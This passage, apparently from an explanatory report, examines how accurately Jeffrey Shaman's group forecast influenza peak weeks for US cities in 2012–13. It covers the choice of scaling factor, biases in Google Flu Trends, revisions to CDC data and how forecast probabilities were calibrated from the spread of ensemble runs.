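With the same ILI+ data, the outbreak is almost at its peak if the factor is 5, but still has a good deal of growth left if it is 2.5. The filter can compensate by raising the number of susceptible people, but a model city has only 100,000 people.

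In 2012–13, even a scaling factor of 2.5 was too large for many cities. Shaman and colleagues multiplied each city's total ILI+ from week 40 to week 12 by 2.5. In 60 of the 108 cities, the result was more than 70,000 infections per 100,000 people, which no city had reached in the seven earlier seasons they used for testing. In 17 cities, it exceeded the entire population. A factor of 5 would have given all 60 cities more than 140,000 infections per 100,000 people. The model cannot produce such an outbreak because people who recover stay immune for years, so its epidemics had to peak and decline while ILI+ was still rising.

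Forecasts made on January 11 tended to be less accurate in cities with larger outbreaks, but the correlation was modest (r = −0.30).

### How the group chose 2.5

On January 11, the group reran that week's forecasts with lower factors. The table compares some of the results with the observed peaks, using the same continuous numbering.

| City | Factor 5 | Factor 2.5 | Factor 2 | Factor 1 | Observed |
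|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 49–50 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 52 |
| Chicago | 50 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| New York | 52 | 53 | 53–54 | 55 | 53 |
| Miami | 51 | 51 | 51 or 55 | 57–58 | 54 |
| St. Louis | 50–51 | 52 | 52 or 54 | 56–57 | 54 |
| Dallas | 50 | 52 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| Houston | 51 | 53 | 53 | 55 | 55 |
| Denver | 53 | 54 | 54–55 | 56–57 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 53 | 55 | 55–56 | 57 | 56 |
| San Francisco | 53 | 55–56 | 56 | 57–58 | 56 |
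| Seattle | 53–54 | 55 | 55 | 57 | 56 |
| Cities fully within one week | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | |

The group did not have the figures for the last column, because most of the cities had yet to peak. ILI+ had been falling for two weeks or more only in Atlanta and Miami, after apparent peaks in week 51 and week 50 respectively. A factor of 2.5 predicted week 51 for both, which was close enough for the group to adopt it for future forecasts alongside the factor of 5. Shaman and colleagues called the choice "guess work at this point".

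One of those two peaks was false, because ILI+ in Miami rose again and reached its maximum in week 2. With a factor of 2, the forecast for Miami included a second, larger peak in week 3, and the group acknowledged that this could happen.

The lower factor helped anyway, increasing the number of cities with accurate forecasts from one to six. Factors of 2 and 1 did equally well, but for different cities. Forecasts with a factor of 1 were right for Chicago, Dallas and Houston, where those with 2.5 were two or three weeks early, but they were at least two weeks late for New York, Miami and St. Louis. No single factor suited every city. Shaman and colleagues later suggested letting the filter estimate the factor during the season, along with the other parameters.

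### New York, Miami and Chicago

For the factor of 2.5, Shaman and colleagues gave the accuracy of each city's forecasts as the percentage of its 150 ensembles whose predicted peak was within one week of the observed peak. The figures for three cities show how differently forecasts can respond to new data.

| Forecast date | New York (peak: week 1) | Miami (week 2) | Chicago (week 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
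| Dec 14 | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Dec 21 | 100% | 85% | 0% |
| Dec 28 | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| Jan 4 | 100% | 22% | 0% |
| Jan 11 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Jan 18 | 100% | 51% | 0% |
| Jan 25 | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| Feb 1 | 100% | 98% | 0% |

The first forecasts of New York's peak ranged from week 52 to week 2. By December 21, they had settled on week 1, which was correct, and later data did not change them. This success was unexpected because, in past seasons, New York's forecasts had not been more accurate when the runs agreed more closely, so agreement was not a good reason to trust them.

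Miami's forecast was right at first but became wrong because it followed the data. On December 21 and 28, the group predicted a peak in week 1, one week before the actual peak. ILI+ then appeared to decline, and by January 11, in week 2, the predicted peak had moved back to week 51. The forecast therefore put the peak three weeks in the past during the week when Miami's ILI+ was highest. It did not fully recover until February, when the peak was clear in the data.

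Chicago's forecasts moved very little and were wrong throughout. At a factor of 2.5, the predictions stayed between week 50 and week 51, two or three weeks before the actual peak. Even on February 15, with data through week 6, none of the 150 ensembles predicted a peak within a week of the real one, though the data already showed when it had occurred. Before the season, Chicago had seemed one of the more dependable cities because its forecasts tended to be accurate when its runs agreed closely. On January 11, the bulletin gave its factor-5 prediction for Chicago a probability of 90–99%. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *First Real-Time Flu Forecast Successful*, Shaman later said that "we did a terrible job in that city" and argued that such failures average out across cities.

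### The result for 108 cities

In the published results for all 108 cities, which use the factor of 2.5, accuracy rose from 18.5% on November 30 to 63.1% on January 4 and a maximum of 73.9% on February 8. The middle columns of the table compare this with the average of the 2013 paper's percentages for the 11 focus cities that have an observed peak. The last column gives the number of these 11 cities with accurate forecasts in the bulletins, which used a factor of 5.

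| Forecast date | 108 cities, factor 2.5 | 11 focus cities, factor 2.5 | Accurate focus cities, factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 30 | 19% | 11% | 1 of 11 |
| Dec 7 | 23% | 12% | 1 of 11 |
| Dec 14 | 32% | 13% | 0 of 11 |
| Dec 21 | 47% | 29% | 1 of 11 |
| Dec 28 | 57% | 45% | 0 of 11, or 1 counting half of New York's 51–52 |
| Jan 4 | 63% | 50% | 1 of 11 |
| Jan 11 | 64% | 55% | 1 of 11 |

These are percentages of ensemble forecasts, 150 for each city, so 63% does not mean that the group got 63% of the cities right. Every ensemble forecast for Birmingham, Alabama, and Kansas City was accurate, from the first week to the last. None was accurate for Phoenix, Chicago, Indianapolis, New Orleans, Dallas or Houston.

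Forecasts were worse for the focus cities than for the rest, perhaps because the focus cities are large. Shaman and colleagues found some evidence that forecasts more than two weeks ahead were better for smaller cities. Forecasts also tended to be better for cities that peaked later, possibly because the filter had more data before the peak. Most of the 108 cities peaked in weeks 2 to 4.

The choice of factor complicates the claim that the forecasts were made in real time. Shaman and colleagues ran several factors every week, including 2.5, so they made these forecasts before the outcomes were known. But they only decided to focus on 2.5 as the season progressed, and they first published its predictions for November and December in the January 11 bulletin. A reader of the January 4 bulletin would have seen the factor-5 predictions, which were accurate for one focus city in 11. The 63.8% for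 January 11 is a fairer test, since the group had stated its preference by then and most cities had not yet peaked.

The gains in accuracy after January are little evidence of forecasting skill, because all 33 major cities in the paper's table had peaked by week 4. By February 8, picking the highest week so far would have given the right answer almost everywhere, while the model's accuracy was 74%. Its remaining errors were in cities like Chicago, where the epidemic in the model did not match the data.

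From December 14 onward, the model's forecasts beat every version of the predictions drawn at random from past seasons by a statistically significant margin. The most informed version started when ILI+ in a city crossed a threshold and added the time that past outbreaks had taken to go from that threshold to their peak. On January 4, the model produced nearly twice as many accurate predictions as the best version, which was right roughly one time in three. From December 21, the forecasts also matched their own city's outcome significantly better than a randomly chosen city's.

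The 2013 paper reported reliable forecasts "with leads of up to 9 weeks," but most leads were two to four weeks, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center.

### Google Flu Trends and the real peak

All these scores depend on observed peaks that the group calculated from Google Flu Trends, and Google's estimates were badly wrong that winter. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared the estimates with clinical records in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. Nationally, CDC's ILI peaked at 6.1% of visits in week 52, but Google's estimate peaked at 10.6% three weeks later. *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013) charts a gap of 6.3 percentage points between the two in the week ending January 19.

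Press coverage is the usual explanation. Influenza led the national evening news, Boston declared a public health emergency, and healthy people probably searched for information about influenza. Shaman, who had given interviews about the forecasts, said "I was part of the problem myself". The strain may also have contributed, since sicker people may search more.

The group first suggested that Google's estimates might be biased on January 4. A week later it posted an analysis in which the bias appeared to change sharply during December, then corrected the analysis because Shaman had used CDC figures in the wrong units. After the correction, the ratio of Google's ILI to the CDC's was fairly steady through week 52 in most regions. The gap became a serious problem in January. Shaman and colleagues compared ILI+ calculated from each source for the ten regions of the US Department of Health and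 Human Services. The Google version averaged 1.61 times the CDC version from October to March, but 2.20 times in weeks 1 to 5.

Overstating every week by the same proportion does not change which week is the peak, but it does make the model's outbreak bigger. Google's ILI+ is 1.61 times the CDC value, so multiplying it by 2.5 has the same effect as multiplying the CDC data by 4. The model then uses up its susceptible people too soon and predicts an early peak.

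If Google's overstatement grows, it can make the observed peak later. Suppose that true ILI+ falls from 3.0% to 2.6% and then 2.3% over three weeks, while Google's estimate goes from 1.4 times the true value to 1.8 and then 2.2 times. The estimates are then 4.2%, 4.7% and 5.1%, so ILI+ appears to rise while it is actually falling. In January 2013, the predictions may have been too early and the observed peak too late.

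The regional data are consistent with this. ILI+ calculated from CDC's ILI peaked in week 52 in nine of the ten regions, and in week 4 in the region containing California, Arizona and Nevada. ILI+ calculated from Google's estimates peaked no earlier than week 1 in any region, and in week 2 or 3 in most. Shaman and colleagues concluded that many outbreaks that seemed to last into January had probably peaked in late December.

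If each city peaked when its CDC region did, the December 21 bulletin was much more accurate than it looked. Its predictions for Denver, Miami, St. Louis, New York, Memphis and Seattle were within a week of week 52. Its predictions for Dallas and Houston were two weeks early instead of five, while those for Los Angeles and San Francisco were still four weeks early. The factor-2.5 forecasts from the same day were within a week of the peak in eight of the 12 cities.

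There are reasons for caution about week 52, though, because the Christmas drop in routine visits pushes up CDC's ILI in that week. The holiday should distort emergency department figures less, since those departments see few routine checkups. Olson and colleagues report that in New York City the share of emergency visits for ILI peaked at 5.9% in week 3, the same week as Google's estimate, which peaked at 12.7%.

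The evidence from Texas is also mixed. According to Texas DSHS's *2012-2013 Texas Influenza Surveillance Activity*, ILI at clinics peaked in week 52, at 11.9% of visits. The share of positive tests peaked in week 51 at public health laboratories and in week 3 at the 27 mostly hospital-based laboratories that report to a national network. By these measures, a prediction of week 50 for Dallas and Houston was one to five weeks early. Influenza B made up 44% of the positive tests from these 27 laboratories, which may have prolonged the season in a way that a single-strain model cannot reproduce.

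The group also tested how well its method predicted each version of regional ILI+. For the CDC version, accuracy ranged from 59.5% for forecasts with data through week 52 to 90% with data through week 5. For the Google version, it fell from 85.2% with data through week 48 to 46.7% with data through week 4, even though forecasts should have been getting easier. The group made the earliest of these forecasts after the fact, from data downloaded in January, so only part of the comparison was done in real time.

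Shaman and colleagues argued that their method deserved credit for predicting the Google-based peak, since they had trained it on Google data, and that CDC data for each city might have made the city forecasts more accurate. That defense is reasonable, but it would have been little help to a hospital in Dallas, because the group had predicted a peak in week 50, while the state's clinics were busiest with ILI in week 52 and the 2013 paper puts the city's peak in week 3.

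## How much do forecasts move because old data were corrected?

In the first week of January 2013, corrections to figures CDC had already published moved the predicted peaks of the 12 focus cities about as much as the new week of data did. The difference between this Friday's prediction and last Friday's therefore reflects both new data on the epidemic and corrections to old data.

### Why the newest figure is the least complete

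CDC corrects its figures as late reports arrive, so the newest figure is based on the fewest reports. Missing reports make counts, such as hospital admissions, too low. They can make proportions, such as the share of tests positive, either too high or too low, because laboratories that report late may have a different share of positive tests from those that report promptly.

The West South Central division (Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana) had an extreme revision for week 51 of 2012. On December 28, CDC reported that 13% of tests there were positive (9 of 68). A week later it had results from 1,393 tests, and the share was 26%. A sample of 68 tests would typically be off by about 5 percentage points by chance, but this one was off by 13, so the first laboratories to report probably differed from the rest.

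ILI+ is proportional to the share of tests that are positive, so a correction to that share changes ILI+ by the same percentage. On December 28, Dallas, Houston and Memphis all seemed to have peaked in week 50. On January 4, their highest week was week 51. By then, CDC's first figure for the share positive in the West South Central division in week 52 was 20%, below the corrected 26% for week 51, so the decline again seemed to have started. On January 11, CDC raised the week 52 figure to 31%.

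If first figures are always too low, the false peak moves a week later each week. Suppose true ILI+ is 1.5%, 1.75%, 2.0% and 2.1% in four successive weeks, and CDC always reports three-quarters of the true figure at first and corrects it a week later. In the third week, a forecaster sees 1.5%, 1.75% and 1.5%, which looks like a peak in the second week. In the fourth, the forecaster sees 1.5%, 1.75%, 2.0% and 1.6%, which looks like a peak in the third.

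The filter cannot distinguish a false decline from a real one, so both usually move the predicted peak earlier. Shaman and colleagues thought the false declines had probably distorted their model's parameters.

The first figures posted that winter were usually too low. Shaman and colleagues compared the first and second postings of the share of flu tests that were positive, for nine census divisions in weeks 47 to 52. The share rose in 46 of the 54 cases and fell in 8. They calculated that if rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than 5 in a million. They suspected that positive results take longer to report, perhaps because laboratories run a confirmation test.

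That probability is too small, because the 54 cases are not independent. Each division's six cases come from largely the same laboratories, so one large laboratory that always sends its positives late could produce all six rises. The nine cases from each week also share the same deadline and holidays. In the extreme case where a division's six changes always go the same way, the data amount to only nine coin tosses, which would all agree by chance once in 256 tries. That is still decent evidence of a bias in late 2012, but little evidence about other winters.

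### The same forecast with corrected data

On January 4, Shaman and colleagues repeated their December 28 forecast with the corrected test results. They left out the data for week 52 and changed nothing else. The predicted peak moved in six of the 12 cities: a week later in St. Louis, Memphis and Seattle, half a week later in Houston and Los Angeles, and half a week earlier in New York.

The table lists this rerun between the two published forecasts, so the first step shows the effect of the corrections and the second shows the effect of adding week 52. The forecasts for Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Denver did not change at either step.

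| City | Dec 28 forecast | Same forecast, corrected data | Jan 4 forecast, with week 52 added | Observed ILI+ peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 50 | 51 | 51 | 54 |
| Memphis | 50 | 51 | 51 | not listed |
| Houston | 50 | 50–51 | 50–51 | 55 |
| Seattle | 51–52 | 52–53 | 53 | 56 |
| Los Angeles | 51–52 | 52 | 53 | 56 |
| New York | 51–52 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| San Francisco | 52 | 52 | 53 | 56 |
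| Miami | 51–52 | 51–52 | 51 | 54 |

Across the 12 cities, corrections to old data moved the predictions by a total of 4.5 weeks, and new data moved them by 4. In St. Louis, Memphis and Houston, the whole change between the two bulletins came from the corrections. The figures for Seattle and Los Angeles are less certain because the group's records of December 28 are inconsistent for both cities.

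The size of a correction was a poor predictor of how far the forecast moved. Corrections doubled the share positive in the divisions that include New York and Dallas, but New York's forecast moved earlier and Dallas's did not move. In the Pacific division the share rose from 15.5% to 16.7%, yet Seattle's forecast moved by a week. Shaman and colleagues explained that a slight shift among the runs can change the predicted week. Some of the movement may also come from the random starting values, but the group did not report a rerun on unchanged data, which would have shown how much.

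The corrections explain little of the error in these forecasts. They changed the forecast peak week for five cities where a peak has been observed. In four of these cities, the forecast was four or five weeks early, and the corrections moved it at most one week closer to the observed peak. In New York, they moved it further away.

### What revisions cost over several seasons

ILI figures usually change less than the test results did in 2012. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 models over the seven seasons from 2010–11 to 2016–17. It found that CDC eventually revised 10% of its first regional ILI figures by more than half a percentage point. The share was more than 51% in region 9, which includes California and Arizona, but under 1% in region 5, around the Great Lakes.

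Reich and colleagues related the size of these revisions to the scores of the four best single models. A score is roughly the average probability that a model gave to the right answer, counting near misses as right. If the first ILI figure was 2.5 to 3.5 points too low, the score fell by 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.39). If it was 1.5 to 2.5 points too high, the score fell by 0.24. These losses are very large compared with the average score of 0.37 for the best of all 22 models, but revisions of that size were rare.

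The result applies less to the peak week than to ILI levels, because it pools seven kinds of forecast and five of them predict a level. A forecast of next week's ILI that starts three points too low will almost certainly be wrong, but the predicted peak week can still be right if the other weeks are too low in the same proportion. Revisions also explain only part of the difference between regions. Region 9 had the most revisions but scored in the middle for forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and region 6, which includes Texas, had the lowest scores.

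Revisions can change the recorded date of an event long after it happens. In the region that includes New York and New Jersey, early data for 2015–16 put the start of the season in week 2. Revisions around week 12 moved it earlier, to week 51, and another in late May moved it to week 4. Models that had been highly confident in week 2 were wrong because the early data were inaccurate.

Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018) tested this directly for the peak week in *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*. They reran their 2016–17 forecasts for the United States and its ten regions as if CDC had published the final ILI figures from the start. The forecasts came from an epidemic model with a Kalman filter, two statistical methods that match the current season to past ones, and a combination of eight models. The table shows the average probability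 (a geometric mean, calculated from their total log scores) that a forecast gave to the right week or the weeks next to it, and the average distance between the predicted and observed peak.

| Method | First-reported data | First-reported data, no nowcast | Final data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic model | 33%, 1.54 weeks | 34%, 1.58 weeks | 37%, 1.50 weeks |
| Statistical methods | 38%, 1.60 weeks | 39%, 1.68 weeks | 44%, 1.63 weeks |
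| Combination of eight | 36%, 1.44 weeks | 36%, 1.52 weeks | 36%, 1.41 weeks |

With perfect data, two of the three methods gave more probability to the right week. The predicted week hardly improved, with a largest gain of 0.04 weeks and no statistically significant changes. This suggests that revisions harm a forecast's probabilities more than its predicted week. The results cover only one season of regional ILI, so the effects could be larger for cities or for ILI+, which also changes when test results are revised.

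### Remedies

Forecasters can measure how much corrections move a forecast only if someone has kept the uncorrected figures. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University has stored each week's version of CDC's data on influenza-like illness (ILI) since the 2014–15 season, so forecasters can test a model on the data available on a given date. For earlier seasons, Reich and colleagues had to let teams use later versions of the data and rely on their best efforts to avoid hindsight. Testing on final data makes a model look better than it would have in real time, by up to six percentage points in Kandula's case.

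Nowcasting estimates flu activity for the week that has ended but has no official figure yet. Kandula and colleagues estimated that week's ILI mainly from Google searches and added it to the end of CDC's series. This raised the average probability that the epidemic model gave the coming figure from about 44% to 53%. It helped the statistical methods about as much but did not improve the combination of eight models. For the peak week, the nowcast reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.08 weeks, which could be chance, and left the probabilities almost unchanged. Estimates from search data can also be wrong, as those from Google Flu Trends were in January 2013.

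On January 4, 2013, Shaman and colleagues suggested assuming a larger observation error when CDC had few tests. In the earlier worked example of the filter, raising the standard deviation of the error from 300 to 600 would cut the weight on the new observation from 64% to 31%, so a bad first figure would move the estimate about half as far. This helps with random errors but does not correct a bias, because the filter still moves toward a figure that is too low, only more slowly. The number of tests is also an incomplete guide to the error. The first figure for the Mid-Atlantic division in week 51 came from 484 tests, enough to keep the chance error near 2 points, but it was 20 points too low. As the group noted, the sample size does not show that a whole city, such as Chicago, has yet to report.

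Forecasters can instead predict how much the early counts will be revised. *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling* (Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle, 2022) tests several ways of doing so. The simplest, rescaling, divides the reported count by the share of cases usually reported by then. First reports of influenza-like illness in the United States contain roughly 70–90% of the eventual cases, so if the usual share is 80% and 800 cases have been reported, the forecaster enters 1,000. A more careful method, imputation, draws many plausible final counts and makes a forecast from each, so the forecast reflects the uncertainty about the count. For national influenza-like illness, both methods gave errors similar to or smaller than those from the uncorrected data, and their prediction intervals contained the true value more often.

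Dropping the latest one to three weeks of data did not improve national ILI forecasts. In simulations by Beesley and colleagues, it helped only when first reports contained less than about half of the eventual cases.

Correction worked less well for individual states, because a state's reporting habits can change between seasons, making a correction factor estimated from the previous winter wrong. In Vermont in 2017–18, case counts were often revised downward, so scaling up the early counts would have made them less accurate. With one of the two forecasting models, uncorrected state data gave the best one-week forecast more often than any single correction did. Beesley and colleagues got better results when they estimated the factor from revisions in the past few weeks of the same season. In their simulations, correcting too much could be much worse than correcting too little.

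Raising the newest figure to correct it removes a false peak like the one in Dallas, but it can also hide a real decline, making an epidemic that has just peaked seem to be still growing. In national ILI, uncorrected data did relatively well just after the peak in seasons when cases fell sharply. Beesley and colleagues scored ILI levels, not peak weeks, so their results don't show which mistake would harm a peak-week forecast more.

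Treating the data as final can similarly make forecasts worse. Kandula and colleagues lowered the probability of outcomes that the current figures seemed to rule out, which improved most of their forecasts. Their forecasts of the season's start were slightly worse as a result, perhaps because they had eliminated weeks that became possible again after a revision.

### Missing reports in 2025–26 and autumn 2026

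The country went through the first five weeks of the 2025–26 influenza season without a national report, and some states paused their own dashboards. CDC's last weekly report before the federal government shutdown covered the week ending September 20, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Experts concerned about limited disease surveillance heading into virus season*. The next came out on November 14 and covered the week ending November 8, as Stanton (2025) reported in *Influenza A cases on the rise*.

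A filter that relied on CDC's weekly reports would have had no data to correct its runs with until mid-November. The gap probably did little harm to peak-week forecasts, because influenza was still scarce when reporting resumed and data from so early in an outbreak are of little use for predicting its peak. In the week reporting resumed, influenza accounted for less than 1% of emergency visits, and hospitals admitted 1,665 patients with it, according to *ED flu visits rise in children* (Becker's Hospital Review).

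Incomplete hospital reporting lasted much longer. The national share of hospitals reporting complete data for the latest week was below 80% in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025), *Flu Hospital Admissions as of January 7, 2026* (2026) and *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026). The January report also listed 25 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico as below 80%, and warned that this could affect the validity of forecasts.

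A constant shortfall in reporting would not affect the timing of the peak, but a changing one can. Suppose a state has 1,000 admissions every week. If the hospitals that report account for 90% of them one week and 70% the next, the count falls from 900 to 700, a 22% drop with no change in the epidemic. New York and Florida were not on the list of states in early January but appeared in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), while Colorado and Mississippi had dropped off.

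The newest figures in autumn 2026 still need the same caution. On November 13, CDC reported that the share of tests positive had fallen in region 9 in the week ending November 7, but said that incomplete reporting might be the reason. Reich and colleagues had found the most revisions to ILI in this region. In CDC's report of November 30, for the week ending November 21, the share rose in region 9 and nationally but fell in regions 4 (the Southeast), 5 (the Great Lakes) and 10 (the Pacific Northwest). The FluSight forecast in the same report was that national hospital admissions would likely increase to between 10,900 and 41,400 by the week ending December 12, so a fall in one region's newest figure was weak evidence that its peak had passed.

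## How is a probability attached to a predicted peak week?

Jeffrey Shaman's group based the probability for a predicted peak week on the success rate of similar forecasts from past winters. For each new ensemble, the group measured how much the predicted peak week varied across the 200 runs. It then found past ensembles with a similar amount of variation and a similar lead. The share of those that had been accurate within one week became the new forecast's probability.

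The usual measure of disagreement among the runs is the variance, the average squared distance of their peak weeks from the mean. Suppose the latest data are for week 52, and City A and City B both have a predicted peak in week 2. In City A, 120 runs peak in week 2, 40 in week 1 and 40 in week 3, so the variance is 80/200 = 0.4. In City B, 60 runs peak in week 2, 70 are one week off, 50 are two weeks off and 20 are three weeks off, split evenly between early and late, so the variance is (70 × 1 + 50 × 4 + 20 × 9)/200 = 2.25.

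The forecaster then turns to a table of past forecasts. The numbers here are invented.

| Predicted peak | Variance under 1 | Variance 1 to 4 | Variance over 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 weeks ahead | 140 of 200 accurate (70%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| 4–6 weeks ahead | 33 of 60 (55%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 240 (25%) |
| 7–9 weeks ahead | 3 of 8 (38%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |

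Both forecasts have a lead of two weeks, so the top row applies. City A's forecast has a 70% chance of being accurate and City B's has a 50% chance, which means a peak in week 1, 2 or 3.

These figures are lower than the share of runs that peak in those three weeks, which is 100% in City A and 65% in City B. They are lower because past ensembles were wrong more often than the agreement among their runs implied. The method corrects for the model's usual overconfidence, but it needs many past cases to do so. The bottom left cell has so few that one more success would raise its figure from 38% to 50%.

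Expected accuracies are calibrated if they match how often the forecasts turn out to be accurate, so about 80% of the forecasts given an 80% probability should be accurate. Calibration alone is easy. About 39% of the forecasts in the invented table were accurate, so a forecaster could attach 39% to every new one and be right on average, but a hospital would not learn which forecasts to trust. Shaman and Kandula compare this to predicting a 50% chance of heads for every coin toss. To be useful, probabilities must also be sharp, meaning that they separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. *Forecasting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Shaman, 2016) gives the example of a peak predicted in five weeks, where the user wants to know whether the chance is 90% or 20%.

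### Do runs that agree tend to be right?

In a 2012 study of New York City, Shaman and Karspeck made weekly forecasts for past flu seasons between 2003 and 2008. The forecasts tended to be more accurate when the model runs agreed more closely. The method could predict the peak more than seven weeks ahead, according to *This Week's Forecast*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health. Shaman warned at the time that success in New York did not guarantee success in Miami.

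To calibrate the 2012–13 forecasts, Shaman and colleagues extended the test to 115 cities and seven seasons, leaving out the two affected by the 2009 pandemic. They ran 125 ensembles for each city and season and made 39 weekly forecasts from each, nearly four million in all. When the predicted peak was one to six weeks ahead, in most census divisions accuracy rose as the ensemble spread shrank. New England, with only three cities in the sample, was the exception. At leads of seven weeks or more, only the Mid-Atlantic, South Atlantic, East North Central and West North Central divisions showed this pattern. Forecasts that the peak had already passed were accurate over a wide range of spreads, so the spread helped little in judging them.

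Pooling all 115 cities produced a smooth relationship between agreement and accuracy at every lead, but the relationship was erratic in single cities. Close agreement went with accurate forecasts at all leads in Chicago but not in Seattle. In New York, where Shaman and Karspeck had discovered the relationship using ILI, it vanished when the group used ILI+ with the 2013 paper's scaling factor. Yet Shaman and colleagues, using a factor of 5, had listed New York in their December 14 bulletin among the cities whose own records worked well. New York's result probably changes with the scaling factor because it is based on too few winters.

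That bulletin also reported that forecasts for the Mountain division had skill only at leads of one to three weeks, while those for the East North Central division, which includes Chicago, had problems at those leads. It found that accuracy stopped improving once the logarithm of the variance fell below about 2.5 to 3, so any closer agreement was little reason for extra trust.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Forecasting Influenza Epidemics in Hong Kong*, Yang, Cowling and colleagues (2015) measured agreement as the percentage of runs that peak in the most common peak week. On average, their forecasts of a peak one to three weeks ahead were accurate within one week 37% of the time. For influenza A/H3N2, accuracy rose to 93% when 80–90% of the runs agreed. It reached at most 53% for influenza B and 43% for H1N1. The 93% is uncertain because Hong Kong had only 16 H3N2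 epidemics in the period.

Shaman and Kandula tested the look-up method on forecasts from ten seasons for 95 cities and 50 states. They built the table from 90% of the forecasts, used it to assign probabilities to the other 10%, and repeated this until every forecast had a probability. The probabilities matched the observed success rates well. But Shaman and Kandula describe splitting the data by forecast rather than by season, so forecasts of the same outbreak may have been in both groups. If so, the test was easier than predicting a new season.

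The probabilities were much less sharp before the peak than after it. Across all forecasts, and using the lead and variance alone, the average expected accuracy was 63% for those that proved correct and 33% for those that did not. For forecasts made before the peak, the averages were 34% and 25%. Most of the ability to tell good forecasts from bad ones therefore came after the peak, when a hospital has less use for it. (Shaman and Kandula also tested a second indicator, how many weeks a forecast had stayed the same, which improved these figures slightly.)

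### What "25–99%" means

Each city had so few past seasons that the group could not tell whether cities really differed in predictability or only seemed to. It therefore estimated the accuracy of each forecast from three sets of records, for the city, its census division and the whole country, and reported the range of estimates. New York's entry on December 21, "52 (25-99%)", means that the lowest estimate of the expected accuracy of week 52 was 25% and the highest was 99%. This range is not a confidence interval for the probability, and the true chance may lie outside it.

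The confidence for a city was a range partly because the three sets of records gave different values and partly because the city's several ensembles had different spreads. On November 30, the variances for Los Angeles ran from 1.3 to 2, which gave a confidence of 20–30% based on regional and national records. Dallas had a variance of 0.25 and a shorter lead, and its confidence was 50–80%.

A range as wide as New York's, from 25% to 99%, is nearly useless for a decision. At 25%, a hospital should plan for other weeks, while at 99% it could reschedule surgery to avoid week 52. The 99% is also doubtful if it came from one city's record. Even if the true success rate were 65%, there would be about a 5% chance of seven successes in seven winters. Running 125 ensembles for each winter does not help, because all 125 are tested against the same peak.

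The ranges became harder to interpret on January 11, when Shaman and colleagues began publishing forecasts with a scaling factor of 2.5. They had no calibration for that factor, so they used probabilities from past forecasts made with a factor of 5 and called those probabilities "highly speculative". With data through week 50, the forecast using the new factor correctly put New York's peak in week 1, but with a confidence of only 20–55%.

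### How the probabilities held up in 2012–13

The table compares the ranges in the December 21 bulletin from Shaman and colleagues with the outcomes. The third column uses each city's observed ILI+ peak, and the fourth uses the peak in CDC's data for the city's region.

| City | Printed range | Accurate by city ILI+ | Accurate by CDC region |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 85–99% | No | Yes |
| Atlanta | 80–99% | No | No |
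| Houston | 75–90% | No | No |
| Dallas | 65–90% | No | No |
| Chicago | 55–95% | No | No |
| Los Angeles | 50–95% | No | No |
| Miami | 40–60% | No | Yes |
| San Francisco | 35–85% | No | No |
| New York | 25–99% | Yes | Yes |
| Denver | 20–60% | No | Yes |
| Memphis | 20–80% | Not listed | Yes |
| Seattle | 0–55% | No | Yes |

The sum of the probabilities is the number of forecasts expected to be accurate. For the 11 cities with an observed ILI+ peak, that number is between five and nine, but only one forecast was accurate. Judged against the regional peaks, six of the 12 forecasts were accurate, near the bottom of the expected range of 5.5 to 10. Those six had been given lower probabilities, with an average range of 32–76%, than the six inaccurate ones, which averaged 60–92%. This is one date and 12 cities, but a hospital that relied on the most confident forecasts would have done worse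 than one that picked at random.

Shaman and colleagues grouped the season's forecasts by lead time and compared their accuracy with the accuracy expected from past seasons. The probabilities matched the observed accuracy more closely across all 108 cities, with the factor of 2.5 and national calibration.

| Predicted peak | Accuracy compared with expectation |
|---|---|
| 7–9 weeks ahead | Much better |
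| 4–6 weeks ahead | About the same. Forecasts with a log variance of 2 were accurate about half the time, slightly more than expected. |
| 1–3 weeks ahead | Worse if the log variance was below 0.25 or above 1.5, better if it was between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Already past | Mostly worse |

In the row for one to three weeks, the ensembles with the closest agreement fell short of expectation, a sign of overconfidence. The success at seven to nine weeks is weak evidence of skill, because any method that predicted a late peak would have done well that winter. A forecast made on November 30, with data through week 47, had that lead only if it predicted a peak in week 2, 3 or 4, and ILI+ peaked in those weeks in most of the 108 cities.

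Shaman and colleagues attributed part of the failure of "already past" forecasts to press coverage that had inflated Google's estimates. *Forecasting influenza outbreak dynamics in Melbourne from Internet search query surveillance data*, a study of similar methods in Australia, notes that such an effect is difficult to quantify. The scaling factor was still too high for many cities and probably contributed to the failure too.

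Regional and city calibrations did worse than the national one. At leads of four to six weeks, accuracy matched the regional records in the West South Central, Mountain and Pacific divisions, but not in most other combinations of region and lead. At one to three weeks, forecasts for Chicago, Dallas, Houston, Memphis and St. Louis were less accurate than expected under all three calibrations, while New York's were more accurate than expected under all three at every level of spread. The national calibration has the advantage of pooling 805 outbreaks, compared with seven for a single city. Its drawback is that it gives every city with the same spread and lead the same probability, even if some cities are harder to predict.

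### An error that every run shares

Spread can reveal only the errors that differ from run to run. Write the peak week of run *i* as

Pᵢ = T + b + eᵢ

where T is the true peak week, b is an error common to all the runs and eᵢ is the error of that run alone. T and b are the same for every run, so they drop out of the variance, which depends only on eᵢ. The runs can agree to within a few days whether b is zero or four weeks, and adding more runs does not change b.

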